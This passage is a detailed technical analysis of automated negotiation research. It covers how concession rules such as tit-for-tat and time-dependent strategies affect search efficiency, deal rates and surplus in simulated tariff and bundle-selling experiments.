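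When both sides use a derivative follower, the results are much worse. Each follower needs consistent replies to learn whether its last step was good, and a counterpart that is also experimenting doesn't give them. The two followers waste far more than random search with fixed concessions but somewhat less with small fractional concessions, although Somefun and colleagues call the results slightly worse than random.

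### How concessions interfere with the search

Somefun and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining waste. First, the derivative follower takes large steps and swings back and forth around the efficient tariff, so agents that are conceding quickly may accept one of these inefficient offers. Second, the seller uses the distance between offers to judge how well its search is going, but concessions change that distance too.

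Both problems appear in the example if the customer concedes by raising its limit 100 cents after each offer. When the third offer arrives, the customer is willing to pay up to 2,100, so it accepts a cost of 2,061 and the deal wastes 61 cents. Three more offers would have reduced the waste to 1 cent. In this model, the waste can never exceed the overlap between the two sides' demands when they agree. Here the overlap was 100, because the customer would pay 2,100 and the seller could have got its 2,500 from a tariff costing the customer 2,000. An ideal search would have found a deal as soon as the demands met, before any overlap developed.

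Now suppose the customer raises its limit by only 25 after each offer. The limit is 1,975 when the customer receives the fourth offer and 2,000 when it receives the fifth. The fifth offer is worse than the fourth, but the gap between the offer and the limit has narrowed from 33 to 23. The customer's reply moves closer, so the seller treats its direction as correct and takes an even larger step the wrong way. Its sixth offer has a price of about 172 cents per article and wastes 259.

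Concessions also move the efficient tariff while the seller is searching for it. With these utility functions, only the fee moves and the efficient price per article stays at 100, but the seller doesn't know this and can only go by the changing distances. Somefun and colleagues also tried Brent's method, a standard technique that finds an optimum by narrowing an interval around it. It performed as well as their own methods while both sides kept their demands fixed, but got worse as soon as the two sides began to concede.

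The random-search results suggest that overlapping demands account for a large part of the waste. Random search ignores the distance between offers, so concessions can't distort its search. Its average waste still rises from 18.81 against a hardhead customer to 44.53 against one that concedes 80 a round. Faster concessions give the agents more bad tariffs to agree on, as in the earlier example of two issues and four weights.

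A search that is sure to end in agreement can thus still end in a poor one. In *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues generalised projecting offers onto one's own curve to any number of agents and issues. They proved that if a deal acceptable to all the agents exists, and the agents are prepared to concede as far as their reservation values, they will reach such a deal. The journal version, *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information*, stresses that this holds whatever concession rule the agents use, but the proof does not guarantee that the deal will be efficient.

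### An earlier result for tit-for-tat

The figures for tit-for-tat are less certain than one would expect from 5,000 runs. *Automated Negotiation and Bundling of Information Goods* (Somefun, Gerding and colleagues, 2004) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with the same customer rules, the same ranges for r and a, and 500 runs per cell. Tit-for-tat was by far the most wasteful rule in that version. With the better search, it wasted 59.60 on average (± 113.27), while the next worst rule, a fixed concession of 80, wasted 25.61.

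Somefun and colleagues explained in 2004 that the customer sometimes saw a very large improvement in the seller's offer and responded with an equally large concession. If this happened close to agreement, the deal could be quite inefficient. This fits how the rule works, because a derivative follower that has found the right direction can produce several large improvements in a row.

Two years later the average was 20.73, about a third as much. The difference is far too large to be chance, even though the earlier experiment had only 500 runs. It probably comes from a change in the implementation, such as the seller's starting demands or the size of its concessions. In both versions, tit-for-tat wastes more than small fractional concessions. Whether it wastes more than large fixed concessions depends on details that the two descriptions of the experiment don't distinguish.

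### How large the losses were

Somefun and colleagues consider the outcomes very efficient overall. The maximum possible waste is the waste from the worst tariff that would give the seller the same utility. Average waste was 1% to 4% of this maximum with the better search, 3% to 6% with random search, and 2% to 9% with two derivative followers. These percentages imply a maximum of roughly 800 units.

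Measuring waste as a share of the maximum inefficiency is generous, because even agents that pick tariffs at random score 6% or less. In 2004 they instead divided the waste by total costs. Tit-for-tat's waste of 59.60 was then about 1.8%, which implies total costs of around 3,300. A loss of 35 units is therefore about 4% of the maximum inefficiency, or about 1% of typical total costs.

The experiment can show which rules waste more, but neither figure measures the share of the gains from trade that the agents failed to realise. The customer's utility includes its budget, and the budgets were only as high as they needed to be for every negotiation to succeed. With higher budgets, the total gains would be larger, so the same waste would be a smaller share of them.

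### Paying for efficiency with time

Somefun and colleagues conclude that large concessions lead to faster but less efficient agreements. They give good evidence for the loss of efficiency, but they don't report how many rounds the negotiations took. We therefore don't know how much time is saved by conceding 80 instead of 20, or how much efficiency is lost for each round saved.

These agents also lose nothing by delaying, because there is no deadline, no charge for messages and no risk that talks will break off. The seller keeps conceding until the customer is satisfied, so a hardhead customer can't lose by holding out. It pays less because the seller makes all the concessions, and its deals are also the most efficient. Against a seller that might walk away, or another hardhead, the same customer could end up with no deal and no surplus.

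Somefun and colleagues suggest that agents should either make small concessions or stop conceding at intervals so that the search can catch up. Ros and Sierra (2006), in *A Negotiation Meta Strategy Combining Trade-off and Concession Moves*, designed an agent that takes roughly the second approach. It holds its aspiration level and searches for better packages, conceding only when the counterpart's latest offer is no improvement on the one before. In their illustration, the agent demands a utility of 0.8 and receives offers worth 0.2, then 0.334, then 0.329. Because the last offer is slightly worse than the second, the agent lowers its demand to 0.751.

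This agent concedes when its search seems to have stalled, so it is less likely to concede while a better package is still easy to find. But a single poor offer triggers a concession, and a counterpart that uses a derivative follower makes poor offers whenever it overshoots. In the tariff example, the agent would have treated the seller's fifth offer as a deadlock, one round before the seller found an almost efficient tariff. Waiting for two or three poor offers in a row would avoid that mistake but take more rounds.

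## A shop that bargains over bundles: how the system works

The online shop that Somefun and colleagues simulated in 2004 looks for a better package when the customer's concessions stall, whereas Ros and Sierra's agent concedes when its search for a better package stalls.

The shop sells ten goods, such as the sections of a news site. A bundle contains at least one good, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible bundles. The customer opens by naming a bundle and a price. The two sides then take turns proposing prices, but only the shop may change the bundle. A customer that dislikes a suggested bundle can only respond with a low offer. In a second version from the same year, described in *Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences Applied to Negotiating*, Somefun, Klos and La Poutré raised the break-off risk from 1% to 2% per round and made the shop learn its customers'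 preferences from scratch.

Klos and colleagues, who developed the system further in their 2009 manuscript, assume that customers have limited "active knowledge": they can judge what a camera with a bag and a tripod is worth to them, but they don't know the catalogue well enough to think of every combination. A real shop could easily let customers propose bundles too. Klos and colleagues left this out because they would have had to invent a rule for how customers choose their proposals.

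### Why the shop looks for the largest gains

Suppose three of the possible bundles have these values in euros. The shop's valuation is the lowest price at which it would sell.

| Bundle | Customer's valuation | Shop's valuation | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Finance and sport | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Finance, sport and culture | 130 | 80 | 50 |

The two sides are about to agree on finance and sport at a price of 85, which gives each of them 15. The shop could instead offer all three sections and raise the price by 10, the difference between its valuations of the two bundles. At 95, the shop would still gain 15, but the customer would gain 35. The shop can improve any deal on a bundle with less than the largest total gains by switching to a bundle with the largest gains and changing the price by the difference in its own valuations. The customer receives the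 entire increase in gains and the shop loses nothing, so the original deal is never Pareto efficient.

For the other half of the proof, suppose the two sides agree on all three sections at 125. The customer gains 5 and the shop gains 45, for a total of 50. A deal that helped one side without hurting the other would need a higher total, and no bundle offers more than 50. Every deal on the best bundle is therefore efficient, however unequally it splits the gains. If several bundles tie for the largest total gains, this holds for all of them.

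The customer would still prefer finance and sport at 85 to all three sections at 125. The proof shows only that the best bundle has some price at which both sides do better than in the first deal. In this example, any price between 95 and 115 works. The shop can therefore search for a bundle separately from bargaining over its price. Since it knows its own valuations, it only has to estimate the customer's.

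### When the largest gains are the wrong target

The proof assumes that each side cares only about its net gain in money and always prefers more. It holds whether or not the customer enjoys the tenth euro as much as the first, but the customer's valuation of a bundle must not depend on the price. If a customer loses interest in extras when the price is high, the best bundle may depend on how the two sides divide the surplus, leaving the shop without a single target.

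The price must also be free to move. Suppose the customer has only 85 euros to spend. To do as well as it does by selling finance and sport for 85, the shop would need 95 for all three sections, which the customer can't pay. Selling finance alone yields too small a gain to leave both sides as well off. The deal on finance and sport is now efficient, although its gains are 20 euros below the maximum. Dobzinski and Paes Leme (2013), in *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, note that when budgets are unlimited or very large, only the outcomes with the highest total value are Pareto-efficient. For tighter budgets they propose a measure that counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. A ban on negative prices would do no harm here, because a shop that never sells below its own valuation doesn't need them.

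Finally, the customer must want at most one bundle. In the learning version, the shop's valuations include a discount for small bundles, but none for bundles of more than three goods. Two bundles of three goods could then create larger gains than any single bundle, so a customer free to buy twice might do better than it would under the supposedly efficient deal.

### When the shop suggests another bundle

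After each offer, the shop estimates how many more rounds the customer would need to reach the shop's valuation at its current pace:

Δt = (v − p) / (p − p′)

Here v is the shop's valuation of the current bundle, p is the customer's latest offer and p′ the one before. The shop then suggests a different bundle with probability

1 − exp(−0.25Δt)

The longer the talks are likely to last, the likelier they are to break off, and the more reason the shop has to try something else. (The first paper prints p′ instead of p in the numerator, which makes every estimate exactly one round longer.)

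Suppose the customer has offered 54 and then 58 euros for the finance and sport bundle. The latest offer is 12 euros below the shop's valuation and the customer is conceding 4 euros per round, so Δt is 3 and the shop suggests another bundle with a probability of 53%. If the customer had repeated the offer of 58 euros, Δt would be infinite and the shop would be certain to suggest another bundle.

The shop considers only bundles that differ from the current one by a single good, so that its suggestions don't seem haphazard. If the current bundle is finance and sport, it can add one of eight other goods or drop one of the two. It ranks these ten bundles by their expected gains from trade, given that the customer is willing to pay at least 58 for finance and sport. Suppose it expects such a customer to value finance, sport and culture together at 124, and finance alone at 62. Subtracting its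 own valuations of 80 and 40 leaves expected gains of 44 and 22, so it suggests adding culture, at a price set by its concession rule.

The simulated time-dependent customers offer a percentage of their valuation, and this percentage rises over time. This customer has offered 54% and 58%. Suppose it now offers 62% for the bundle with culture. That is 80.60 euros, which is 0.60 more than the shop's valuation, while its best earlier offer was 12 euros below the shop's valuation. Because the new offer is better for the shop, it moves its search to the new bundle and considers its neighbours next.

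If the offer had been no better, the shop in the learning version would have returned to finance and sport for one offer and then suggested the next bundle in its ranking. The first version also has an intermediate case, in which the customer's reply is better than before, but by no more than a set threshold. The shop then keeps bargaining over the suggested bundle without moving its search.

A search that changes one good at a time can get stuck. *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs* (Robu, Somefun and La Poutré, 2005) gives an example with four goods that cost the seller 2 dollars each. The first is worth 7 dollars to the buyer and the second 5, but together they are worth 5 less than the sum. The third and fourth are worth nothing alone, but each adds 4 when the buyer also has the second. If the search starts with only the first good, the gains from trade are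 5, and adding any one of the others lowers them to 3. The second, third and fourth goods together would give gains of 7.

### How the customer's pace limits the search

A customer that concedes quickly reaches an acceptable price sooner, but it also lowers Δt, which makes the shop less likely to look for a better bundle. The table shows both effects for a customer that opens at 50 for finance and sport and raises its offer by a fixed amount each round. The table follows the customer until the offer reaches the shop's valuation of 70, ignoring break-offs.

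| Increase per round | Rounds from 50 to 70 | Chance of a suggestion after the second offer | Chance of at least one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 63% | 92% |
| 5 | 4 | 53% | 78% |
| 10 | 2 | 22% | 22% |

The customer that concedes 10 a round reaches 70 in a fifth of the time the slowest customer takes, with less risk of the negotiation breaking off. But in 78% of cases the shop never suggests another bundle. If the customer and the shop then settle on finance and sport, they miss out on 20 of the 50 euros available. A customer that opened with the best bundle would lose nothing by conceding this fast.

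Under the formula in Klos and colleagues' manuscript, the shop also stops making suggestions once the customer's offer reaches the shop's valuation, even if the shop is still asking for more. Their text instead describes the estimate as the point where the customer's offers would meet the shop's planned asking prices. Those prices are above the valuation, so a shop that followed the text would keep searching for longer.

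Somefun and colleagues tested the first version with customers drawn from 100 different distributions of preferences. The customers followed a time-dependent rule, a tit-for-tat rule that returned a random fraction of each improvement, or one that returned all of it. At low thresholds the results were similar for all three. The final bundle was roughly 70% of the way from the lowest possible gains to the highest, and the shop achieved roughly 60% of the improvement available from the starting bundle. Both figures were about 20% better than those of a shop that suggested neighbouring bundles at random. The advantage had almost disappeared at a threshold of 0.5, because the shop then rarely moved its search. (The learning version did reveal a clear difference between time-dependent and tit-for-tat customers.)

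### Learning from anonymous bids

In the first version, Somefun and colleagues gave the shop the distribution of its customers' valuations. A real shop would have to find out these valuations, and customers have good reason to understate them.

The learning version uses pairs of consecutive bids. In the example, the customer bids 58 for finance and sport, then 80.60 for the bundle with culture. The second bid is 22.60 higher, and culture adds 10 to the shop's valuation, so adding it seems to raise the gains from trade by 12.60. The shop records this figure for the pair of bundles, and its negative for the opposite switch, without storing the customer's identity. It then averages the figures from all customers who bid on the same pair. Since it only compares neighbouring bundles, it has 5,110 pairs to learn about instead of more than 520,000.

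When a customer understates its valuations, the difference between two bids is less distorted than either bid alone. If a customer always bids 40 euros below its valuation, the difference between its bids for two bundles equals the difference between its valuations. A customer also concedes a little from one bid to the next, which introduces an error into the difference. Somefun and colleagues keep this error small by having the shop return to the original bundle before every new suggestion, so that the two bids are always consecutive. Klos and colleagues add that some customers bid on the two bundles in the opposite order, which partly offsets the error.

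The cancellation is weaker for customers that understate by a percentage, as the time-dependent customers in these experiments do. Adding culture raises the gains by 20, so the estimate of 12.60 is too low but has the right sign. If the shop had suggested finance alone, the customer would have bid 62% of 60, or 37.20, which is 20.80 less than its previous bid. Dropping sport lowers the shop's valuation by 30, so the shop would record an improvement of 9.20 when the gains actually fall by 10. Averaging over both orders would still show an improvement of 6. Low bids therefore make cheap bundles look better than they are, and this bias disappears only as customers' bids approach their true valuations.

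Early estimates are also unreliable because they rest on few bids, so the shop picks which neighbouring bundle to suggest at random. Each neighbour's probability is proportional to exp(λ × estimated change in gains), where λ starts very small and grows over time. If one neighbour looks 10 euros better than another, the shop is only 1.1 times as likely to pick it when λ is 0.01, but 20 times as likely when λ is 0.3.

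Klos and colleagues tested this method on ten runs of 12,000 customers with time-dependent rules. The customers valued some pairs and triples of goods above or below the sum of their separate values. At first the shop did no better than one making random suggestions. Eventually it achieved about 85% of the improvement in gains achieved by a shop that knew the true distribution of valuations, and it closed deals with the same share of customers. Gains were counted for the bundle under discussion when talks ended, even if there was no deal, so the 85% measures how well the shop searched, and some of the gains were never realised.

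### From ten goods to twenty

With twenty goods there are 1,048,575 bundles, too many for the shop to keep an average for every neighbouring pair. Klos and colleagues' second method instead assumes that a customer's valuation is the sum of separate values for single goods, pairs and triples. That leaves 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 numbers to estimate. No customer would stay long enough to reveal them all, so the shop learns a few from each:

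1. It bargains over one bundle for several rounds without changing it, and fits a curve to the way the customer's bids rise.
2. It suggests a series of bundles that involve only four to six goods, and divides each bid by the fitted curve to estimate the customer's valuation.
3. It solves for the values of those goods and their combinations. Four goods involve 14 numbers and six involve 41.
4. It checks whether the results predict the customer's next bids, and discards them if they don't.
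5. It combines the results from many customers to estimate the average values and how they vary together.

Dividing by the curve corrects for customers that understate by a percentage, which the simpler method can't do. But the shop has to guess the curve's general shape, such as linear or exponential. The curve also depends only on the round, so it suits a time-dependent customer better than a tit-for-tat customer, whose bids depend on what the shop has just offered.

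In 30 runs of 5,000 customers each, the shop needed only about the first 500 customers to match a shop that knew the true distribution. It learned quickly because it kept each of those customers negotiating for about 55 rounds. With a 2% risk of break-off in each round, only about a third of negotiations would last that long, and many of the deals the shop lost were with these early customers. Klos and colleagues acknowledge that the shop essentially exploits them, and say that a real shop would have to spread the learning over more people. They tested at most twenty goods because they had to check every bundle to find the best one, although the method itself could handle more.

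Later systems search much larger sets of bundles. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations* (Robu and Klein, 2025) also looks for the largest gains from trade, but uses a mediator that questions both sides. The mediator splits the goods into groups that interact only through a few shared goods, then solves each group separately. Robu and Klein completed runs with up to 200 yes-or-no issues and estimated the work required for 2,000.

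In 2005, Robu and colleagues did without a mediator in negotiations over 50 goods, with the same 2% risk of break-off. Their seller knows in advance which goods might interact, and learns the rest from the bundles the buyer asks for. The agreed bundles had about 97% of the largest possible gains. In every round, the seller first looks for the best bundle, then applies its concession rule to set the price. Robu and colleagues report that the accuracy of this search doesn't depend significantly on how the agents concede on price. In the earlier shop, a customer's fast concessions cut the search short because the shop looked at other bundles only when progress on price was slow.

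## Why tit-for-tat customers closed more deals worth less

*Online Learning of Aggregate Knowledge about Non-linear Preferences* (Somefun, Klos and La Poutré) tested the bundle shop against customers who conceded by either a time-dependent or a tit-for-tat rule. The time-dependent customers got more valuable bundles, while the tit-for-tat customers settled sooner and closed more deals. The experiment reports the numbers of deals and rounds together with the surplus, unlike the tournament and the tariff experiment.

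### Two kinds of customer

The experiment had ten runs of 12,000 customers. Each run had its own random distribution of customers' valuations, and the shop's valuations stayed the same throughout the run. The ten goods fell into three groups of three or four. The best bundle was one of these groups for roughly 20% to 40% of customers, and for the rest it usually differed from a group by one or two goods.

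Every customer opened with a bundle that differed from its best one by three goods. Since the shop changed one good at a time, it needed at least three successful suggestions to reach the best bundle, and each unsuccessful suggestion used up two offers.

Somefun and colleagues simulated each customer under both rules, so differences in preferences can't explain the results:

- **Time-dependent:** in round t, the customer bids its valuation × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.03t)). It opens at half its valuation and closes about 3% of the remaining gap each round.
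- **Tit-for-tat:** the customer also opens at half its valuation, then follows the same rule as the tit-for-tat customers in the tariff experiment, matching in full any improvement it sees in the shop's offers.

The shop always used a time-based concession strategy. It opened at one and a half times its own valuation and came down at the same 3% rate. Talks had a 2% risk of breaking down in each round.

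The customers faced three versions of the shop. One learned from earlier customers' bids, one knew the distribution of valuations from the start, and one suggested neighbouring bundles at random. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

| Shop | Customers | Gains from trade of final bundle | Rounds per deal | Deals per 12,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Time-dependent | 863 | 8.24 | 10,314 |
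| Learning | Tit-for-tat | 797 | 5.16 | 11,025 |
| Informed | Time-dependent | 940 | 8.01 | 10,341 |
| Informed | Tit-for-tat | 876 | 4.71 | 11,114 |
| Random | Time-dependent | 778 | 13.71 | 9,172 |
| Random | Tit-for-tat | 728 | 7.37 | 10,497 |

For comparison, the customers' opening bundles had average gains of 439, and the best bundles 1,203.

With every version of the shop, the tit-for-tat customers ended with a bundle worth 50 to 66 less than the other kind of customer did. They needed 37% to 46% fewer rounds and closed 710 to 1,325 more deals. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. With the learning shop, for example, the standard deviation of the final gains was below 5 for both kinds of customer.

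The apparent loss of surplus depends on the scale. With the learning shop, time-dependent customers' final bundles had 72% of the largest possible gains from trade, and tit-for-tat customers' had 66%. Somefun and colleagues measure from the worst bundle, which has gains of about −1,024, and get 85% and 82%. The final bundles achieved 52% and 43% of the improvement available from the opening bundle. This last scale is the most informative about the search because no customer started near the worst bundle.

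The informed shop did better with tit-for-tat customers than the learning shop did with time-dependent ones, on all three measures. The surplus lost to fast agreement therefore depends on how well the shop searches, because a shop that searches well can find a good bundle in the few rounds it has. Without a good search, quick agreement can waste joint value even when almost every negotiation succeeds. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of language-model agents agreed 96.2% of the time, in about six turns, but the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value.

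### How a better bundle ends the search

Somefun and colleagues attribute the results to how a tit-for-tat customer responds to a good suggestion. The customer concedes the whole increase in the gains from trade, plus whatever the shop has conceded. The two sides then agree sooner and break off fewer negotiations, but the shop has less time to search for deals with larger gains.

In the earlier example of news sections, the customer values finance and sport at 100 euros and the shop values them at 70. Adding culture raises these valuations to 130 and 80. The customer bids 50 for finance and sport, and the shop asks for 105. A tit-for-tat customer has seen only one offer from the shop, so it repeats its bid of 50, and the shop is then certain to suggest another bundle.

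The shop adds culture and asks for 118.82. Accepting the first offer would have cost the customer 5 euros more than the bundle was worth to it, but the second would give it a gain of 11.18. The offer has improved by 16.18, so the customer lowers the gain it demands by the same amount, from 50 to 33.82, and bids 96.18. (The gains from trade rose by 20, but the shop's asking margin also rose by 3.82, because it is a percentage of a larger valuation.)

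The improvement narrows the gap twice. First the shop's offer gets 16.18 euros closer to the customer's demand, and then the customer lowers its demand by another 16.18. The gap falls from 55 euros to less than 23, although the shop hasn't reduced its margin.

The bid of 96.18 is also above the shop's valuation of 80, so the shop stops suggesting bundles, as its formula dictates. A time-dependent customer would have bid only 68.79 at this point and would not have reached 80 until round 9, counting the opening bid as round 0. The shop could have used the rounds in between to look for a better bundle. In this example it has already found the best of the three bundles, but in the experiment the shop was still two goods away from the best bundle after one successful suggestion.

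Somefun and colleagues also recorded the gains of the bundle around which the shop was searching when the talks ended, and these figures support this explanation. The shop searches around a suggested bundle only after the customer has made a better bid for it and the talks have continued. If the two sides agree on a new suggestion immediately, the search never moves to that bundle.

With time-dependent customers, the learning shop's search had moved from a bundle worth 439 to one worth 764, and the final bundle was worth 863. With tit-for-tat customers, it had moved only to 549, and the final bundle was worth 797. About 70% of the improvement for tit-for-tat customers therefore came from a suggestion whose neighbours the shop had not yet explored, compared with about 24% for time-dependent customers. The informed and random shops had almost the same shares.

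Even a bad suggestion can speed up agreement with a tit-for-tat customer. Suppose the shop had added science instead of culture, and science is worth 5 euros to the customer and 15 to the shop. The shop asks 126.24 for the larger bundle, which is a worse offer for the customer, so the customer concedes nothing. The shop then returns to finance and sport at 102.96. This offer is 18.28 better for the customer than the previous one, so the customer raises its bid for finance and sport from 50 to 68.28, even though the shop has lowered its price for that bundle by only 2.04.

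When the shop withdraws a bad offer, the tit-for-tat customer treats this as a concession and makes one in return. This follows from the rule as Somefun and colleagues describe it, although they don't discuss the effect. It may help explain why tit-for-tat customers settled in little more than half the rounds with the random shop, which presumably made the most bad offers.

Time-dependent customers, by contrast, still bid only 61% of their valuation after eight rounds, while the shop asks for 139% of its own. If both sides accept any offer at least as good as their own next one, they can agree at that point only on a bundle worth at least 2.3 times as much to the customer as to the shop. Slow concessions therefore give the shop more time to search and prevent many poor bundles from being sold early. This filter is crude because it depends on the ratio of the two valuations, while the gains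 from trade are the difference between them. In the example, finance alone would become acceptable slightly earlier than finance and sport together, even though its gains are smaller.

Worse learning doesn't seem to explain the lower gains with tit-for-tat customers, since the informed shop, which had nothing to learn, shows almost the same difference between the two kinds of customer. Tit-for-tat bids exaggerate the value of a good suggestion. From the bids in the example, the learning shop would estimate that adding culture raises the gains by 36.18, when the true figure is 20. From a time-dependent customer's bids, it would estimate only 7.31. But both estimates have the right sign, and Somefun and colleagues found that the learning shop came equally close to the informed shop's performance with both kinds of customer.

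### Why the shop lost fewer deals

The length of the talks accounts for nearly all of the difference in deal rates, according to a calculation that Somefun and colleagues don't make. With a 2% risk of breakdown per round, talks with time-dependent customers would survive 8.24 rounds with probability 0.98^8.24, or about 85%, and talks with tit-for-tat customers would survive 5.16 rounds with a probability of about 90%. The learning shop actually closed deals with 86% of time-dependent customers and 92% of tit-for-tat customers.

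Leaving out the last round improves the match. The shop can accept a bid before the simulation checks for a break-off, so that round may carry no risk.

| Shop | Customers | Predicted deal rate, without the closing round | Actual deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Time-dependent | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Learning | Tit-for-tat | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Informed | Time-dependent | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| Informed | Tit-for-tat | 92.8% | 92.6% |
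| Random | Time-dependent | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| Random | Tit-for-tat | 87.9% | 87.5% |

The predictions should be slightly too high, because the average number of rounds covers only completed deals, and they are too high by less than one percentage point. Almost every failed negotiation must therefore have been interrupted by chance before the two sides could agree. Tit-for-tat customers closed more deals because they spent fewer rounds at risk of interruption, not because they were more willing to accept bundles that time-dependent customers would have refused for good.

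The calculation also helps with an inconsistency in the paper. The caption to a graph of the learning shop's deals gives 11,381 deals with time-dependent customers and 11,554 with tit-for-tat customers, which would be 95% and 96% of talks. Talks as long as those the paper reports could not succeed that often with a 2% risk. The caption's counts would fit a risk of less than 1%, so they may come from a different run. The main table's counts fit the reported number of rounds, so they are the better ones to use.

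### What the extra deals were worth

We can compare the two kinds of customer overall by the surplus per attempted negotiation. Somefun and colleagues don't report it, but multiplying the deal rate by the average gains of the final bundle gives a rough estimate. With the learning shop, the estimate is 742 for time-dependent customers and 733 for tit-for-tat customers, a difference of about 1%. With the informed shop the two estimates are practically equal, and with the random shop the estimate is 7% higher for tit-for-tat customers.

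The estimate multiplies the average gains by the deal rate, but that average includes bundles that were under discussion when talks broke off and were never traded. The estimate is therefore accurate only if these bundles were as good as the ones customers bought. They were probably worse, because many talks broke off before the shop had found a good bundle. If so, the bundles that customers bought were better than the reported average.

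A more pessimistic assumption is that the failed talks ended, on average, with a bundle no better than the opening one, worth 439. The last column shows the average minus those unrealised gains.

| Shop | Customers | Surplus per attempt, failed talks as good as deals | Surplus per attempt, failed talks worth 439 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Time-dependent | 742 | 802 |
| Learning | Tit-for-tat | 733 | 762 |
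| Informed | Time-dependent | 810 | 879 |
| Informed | Tit-for-tat | 811 | 844 |
| Random | Time-dependent | 595 | 674 |
| Random | Tit-for-tat | 637 | 673 |

The second assumption favours the time-dependent customers because more of their talks failed. Under it, they finish about 4% to 5% ahead with the two shops that search well, and level with the random shop. The true values probably lie between those in the two columns. Under either assumption, the tit-for-tat customers' extra deals make up for much or all of the surplus they lose by settling early, and for more of it when the shop searches badly.

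Separate averages for completed deals would have settled the question. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports each side's average utility over all negotiations, counting failures as zero, and also over completed deals alone.

These figures also don't show which rule is better for the customer, because Somefun and colleagues don't report prices. In the news example, if the shop makes no further suggestions after adding culture, the tit-for-tat customer pays 107.09 euros for the three sections and the time-dependent customer pays 99.30. The tit-for-tat customer therefore gains almost 8 euros less, but it settles in round 13 instead of round 25. With a 2% risk of breakdown per round, it has a 78% chance of reaching a deal, against 62% for the time-dependent customer. Its expected gain is then about 18 euros, compared with 19 for the time-dependent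 customer, so its better chance of a deal makes up for most of the higher price.

### How the break-off risk tips the balance

The near-tie depends heavily on the 2% risk. The next table gives the estimated surplus per attempt for other risks. The estimates assume that the agents behave as before, that deals take the same average number of rounds, that the closing round carries no risk, and that failed talks end with bundles as good as those in deals. The figures for 2% use the actual deal rates.

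| Shop | Customers | No risk | 2% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Time-dependent | 863 | 742 | 596 |
| Learning | Tit-for-tat | 797 | 733 | 644 |
| Informed | Time-dependent | 940 | 810 | 656 |
| Informed | Tit-for-tat | 876 | 811 | 724 |
| Random | Time-dependent | 778 | 595 | 405 |
| Random | Tit-for-tat | 728 | 637 | 525 |

The time-dependent customers would be ahead with every shop if talks never broke off, but behind with every shop at a 5% risk of breakdown, and by 23% with the random one. Under these assumptions, the two rules break even at a risk of about 2.5% for the learning shop, 2.1% for the informed shop and 1% for the random shop. If failed talks ended with worse bundles than deals did, the break-even risks would be higher.

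The estimates for no risk and for 5% risk are both rough. With no risk, the longest talks would run to completion and give the shop more time to search, so the time-dependent customers might do better than the table suggests. At 5%, many of the longest talks would break off but the shorter ones would often still succeed, so the deal rate would fall somewhat less than an estimate based on the average length implies.

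Somefun and colleagues happened to choose a risk close to the break-even point for the two better shops. Their first version of the shop used a risk of 1%, at which the same calculation gives the learning shop 803 with time-dependent customers and 765 with tit-for-tat customers. That setting would have favoured the slower, time-dependent rule.

A constant risk of breakdown is a simplification, and *Two-party Bargaining Processes* notes that the risk often rises when talks reach a stalemate. A time-dependent customer raises its bid for a given bundle every round, however little the shop offers, while a tit-for-tat customer repeats its bid if the shop's offers don't improve. If repeated bids made a breakdown more likely, tit-for-tat customers would lose some of their advantage in number of deals, at least with a shop that had stopped conceding and had no better bundle to suggest.

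### Speed or imitation?

The time-dependent customer concedes according to the time elapsed, while the tit-for-tat customer imitates the shop's concessions, but the time-dependent customer is also slower to concede. It needs 23 rounds to close half of its opening gap, almost three times as many as its average deal with the learning shop took. Somefun and colleagues did not test a faster time-dependent customer in this experiment, so the results can't show whether imitation or speed reduced the gains from trade.

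The news example can separate the two. The table adds a time-dependent customer that closes about 10% of its remaining gap each round, while the shop still concedes at 3%. It shows when the two sides agree if the shop never changes the bundle, and when they agree if the shop changes it only once, by adding culture in its second offer.

| Customer | Deal on finance and sport | Chance of a suggestion in the shop's second offer | Deal if the shop adds culture | Bid with culture reaches the shop's valuation |
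|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-dependent, 3% | Round 35 | 96% | Round 25 | Round 9 |
| Time-dependent, 10% | Round 18 | 55% | Round 12 | Round 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Round 52 | 100% | Round 13 | Round 2 |

If the bundle never changes, the tit-for-tat customer concedes more slowly than either time-dependent customer. It only matches the shop's price cuts, which are a percentage of the shop's valuation, and the shop's valuation is lower than the customer's. For each euro that the slower time-dependent customer concedes, the tit-for-tat customer concedes about 70 cents. It concedes quickly only when the shop suggests a better bundle, and then it settles at about the same time as the faster time-dependent customer.

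The faster time-dependent customer also interferes with the shop's search. The shop is much less likely to suggest another bundle in its second offer, and it has almost no time to explore further after adding culture. A customer can therefore end the search early by conceding quickly over time, even if it doesn't imitate the shop.

How fast the tit-for-tat customer concedes also depends on how fast the shop does. Suppose the shop closed only 1% of its gap each round and had no better bundle to suggest. The tit-for-tat customer would need 155 rounds to agree on finance and sport, while the slower time-dependent customer would need 55. If talks had a 2% risk of breaking down each round, tit-for-tat would lead to fewer deals, because only about 4% of its talks would last long enough, compared with about a third of the time-dependent customer's.

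The first version of the shop provides some indirect evidence that how fast customers concede matters more than whether they imitate the shop. In that version, Somefun and colleagues had time-dependent customers concede much faster, closing half of the opening gap in about two to seven rounds. Their results were then similar to those of tit-for-tat customers, as long as the shop moved its search readily. But the first version also had a lower break-off risk, a faster shop and customers with simpler preferences, and any of these could have contributed.

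The 2006 tariff experiment by Somefun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They varied how fast a single rule conceded, and larger fixed concessions reduced efficiency even without imitation.

The later bundle experiments by Klos and colleagues can't show whether speed explains the loss, because all of their customers were time-dependent. A direct test would need time-dependent customers that concede at several speeds, including one that settles in about five rounds, and tit-for-tat customers that return only part of each improvement they receive. If customers of both types that settled equally fast also got equally good bundles, speed would explain the loss.

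## What theory says about how fast to concede

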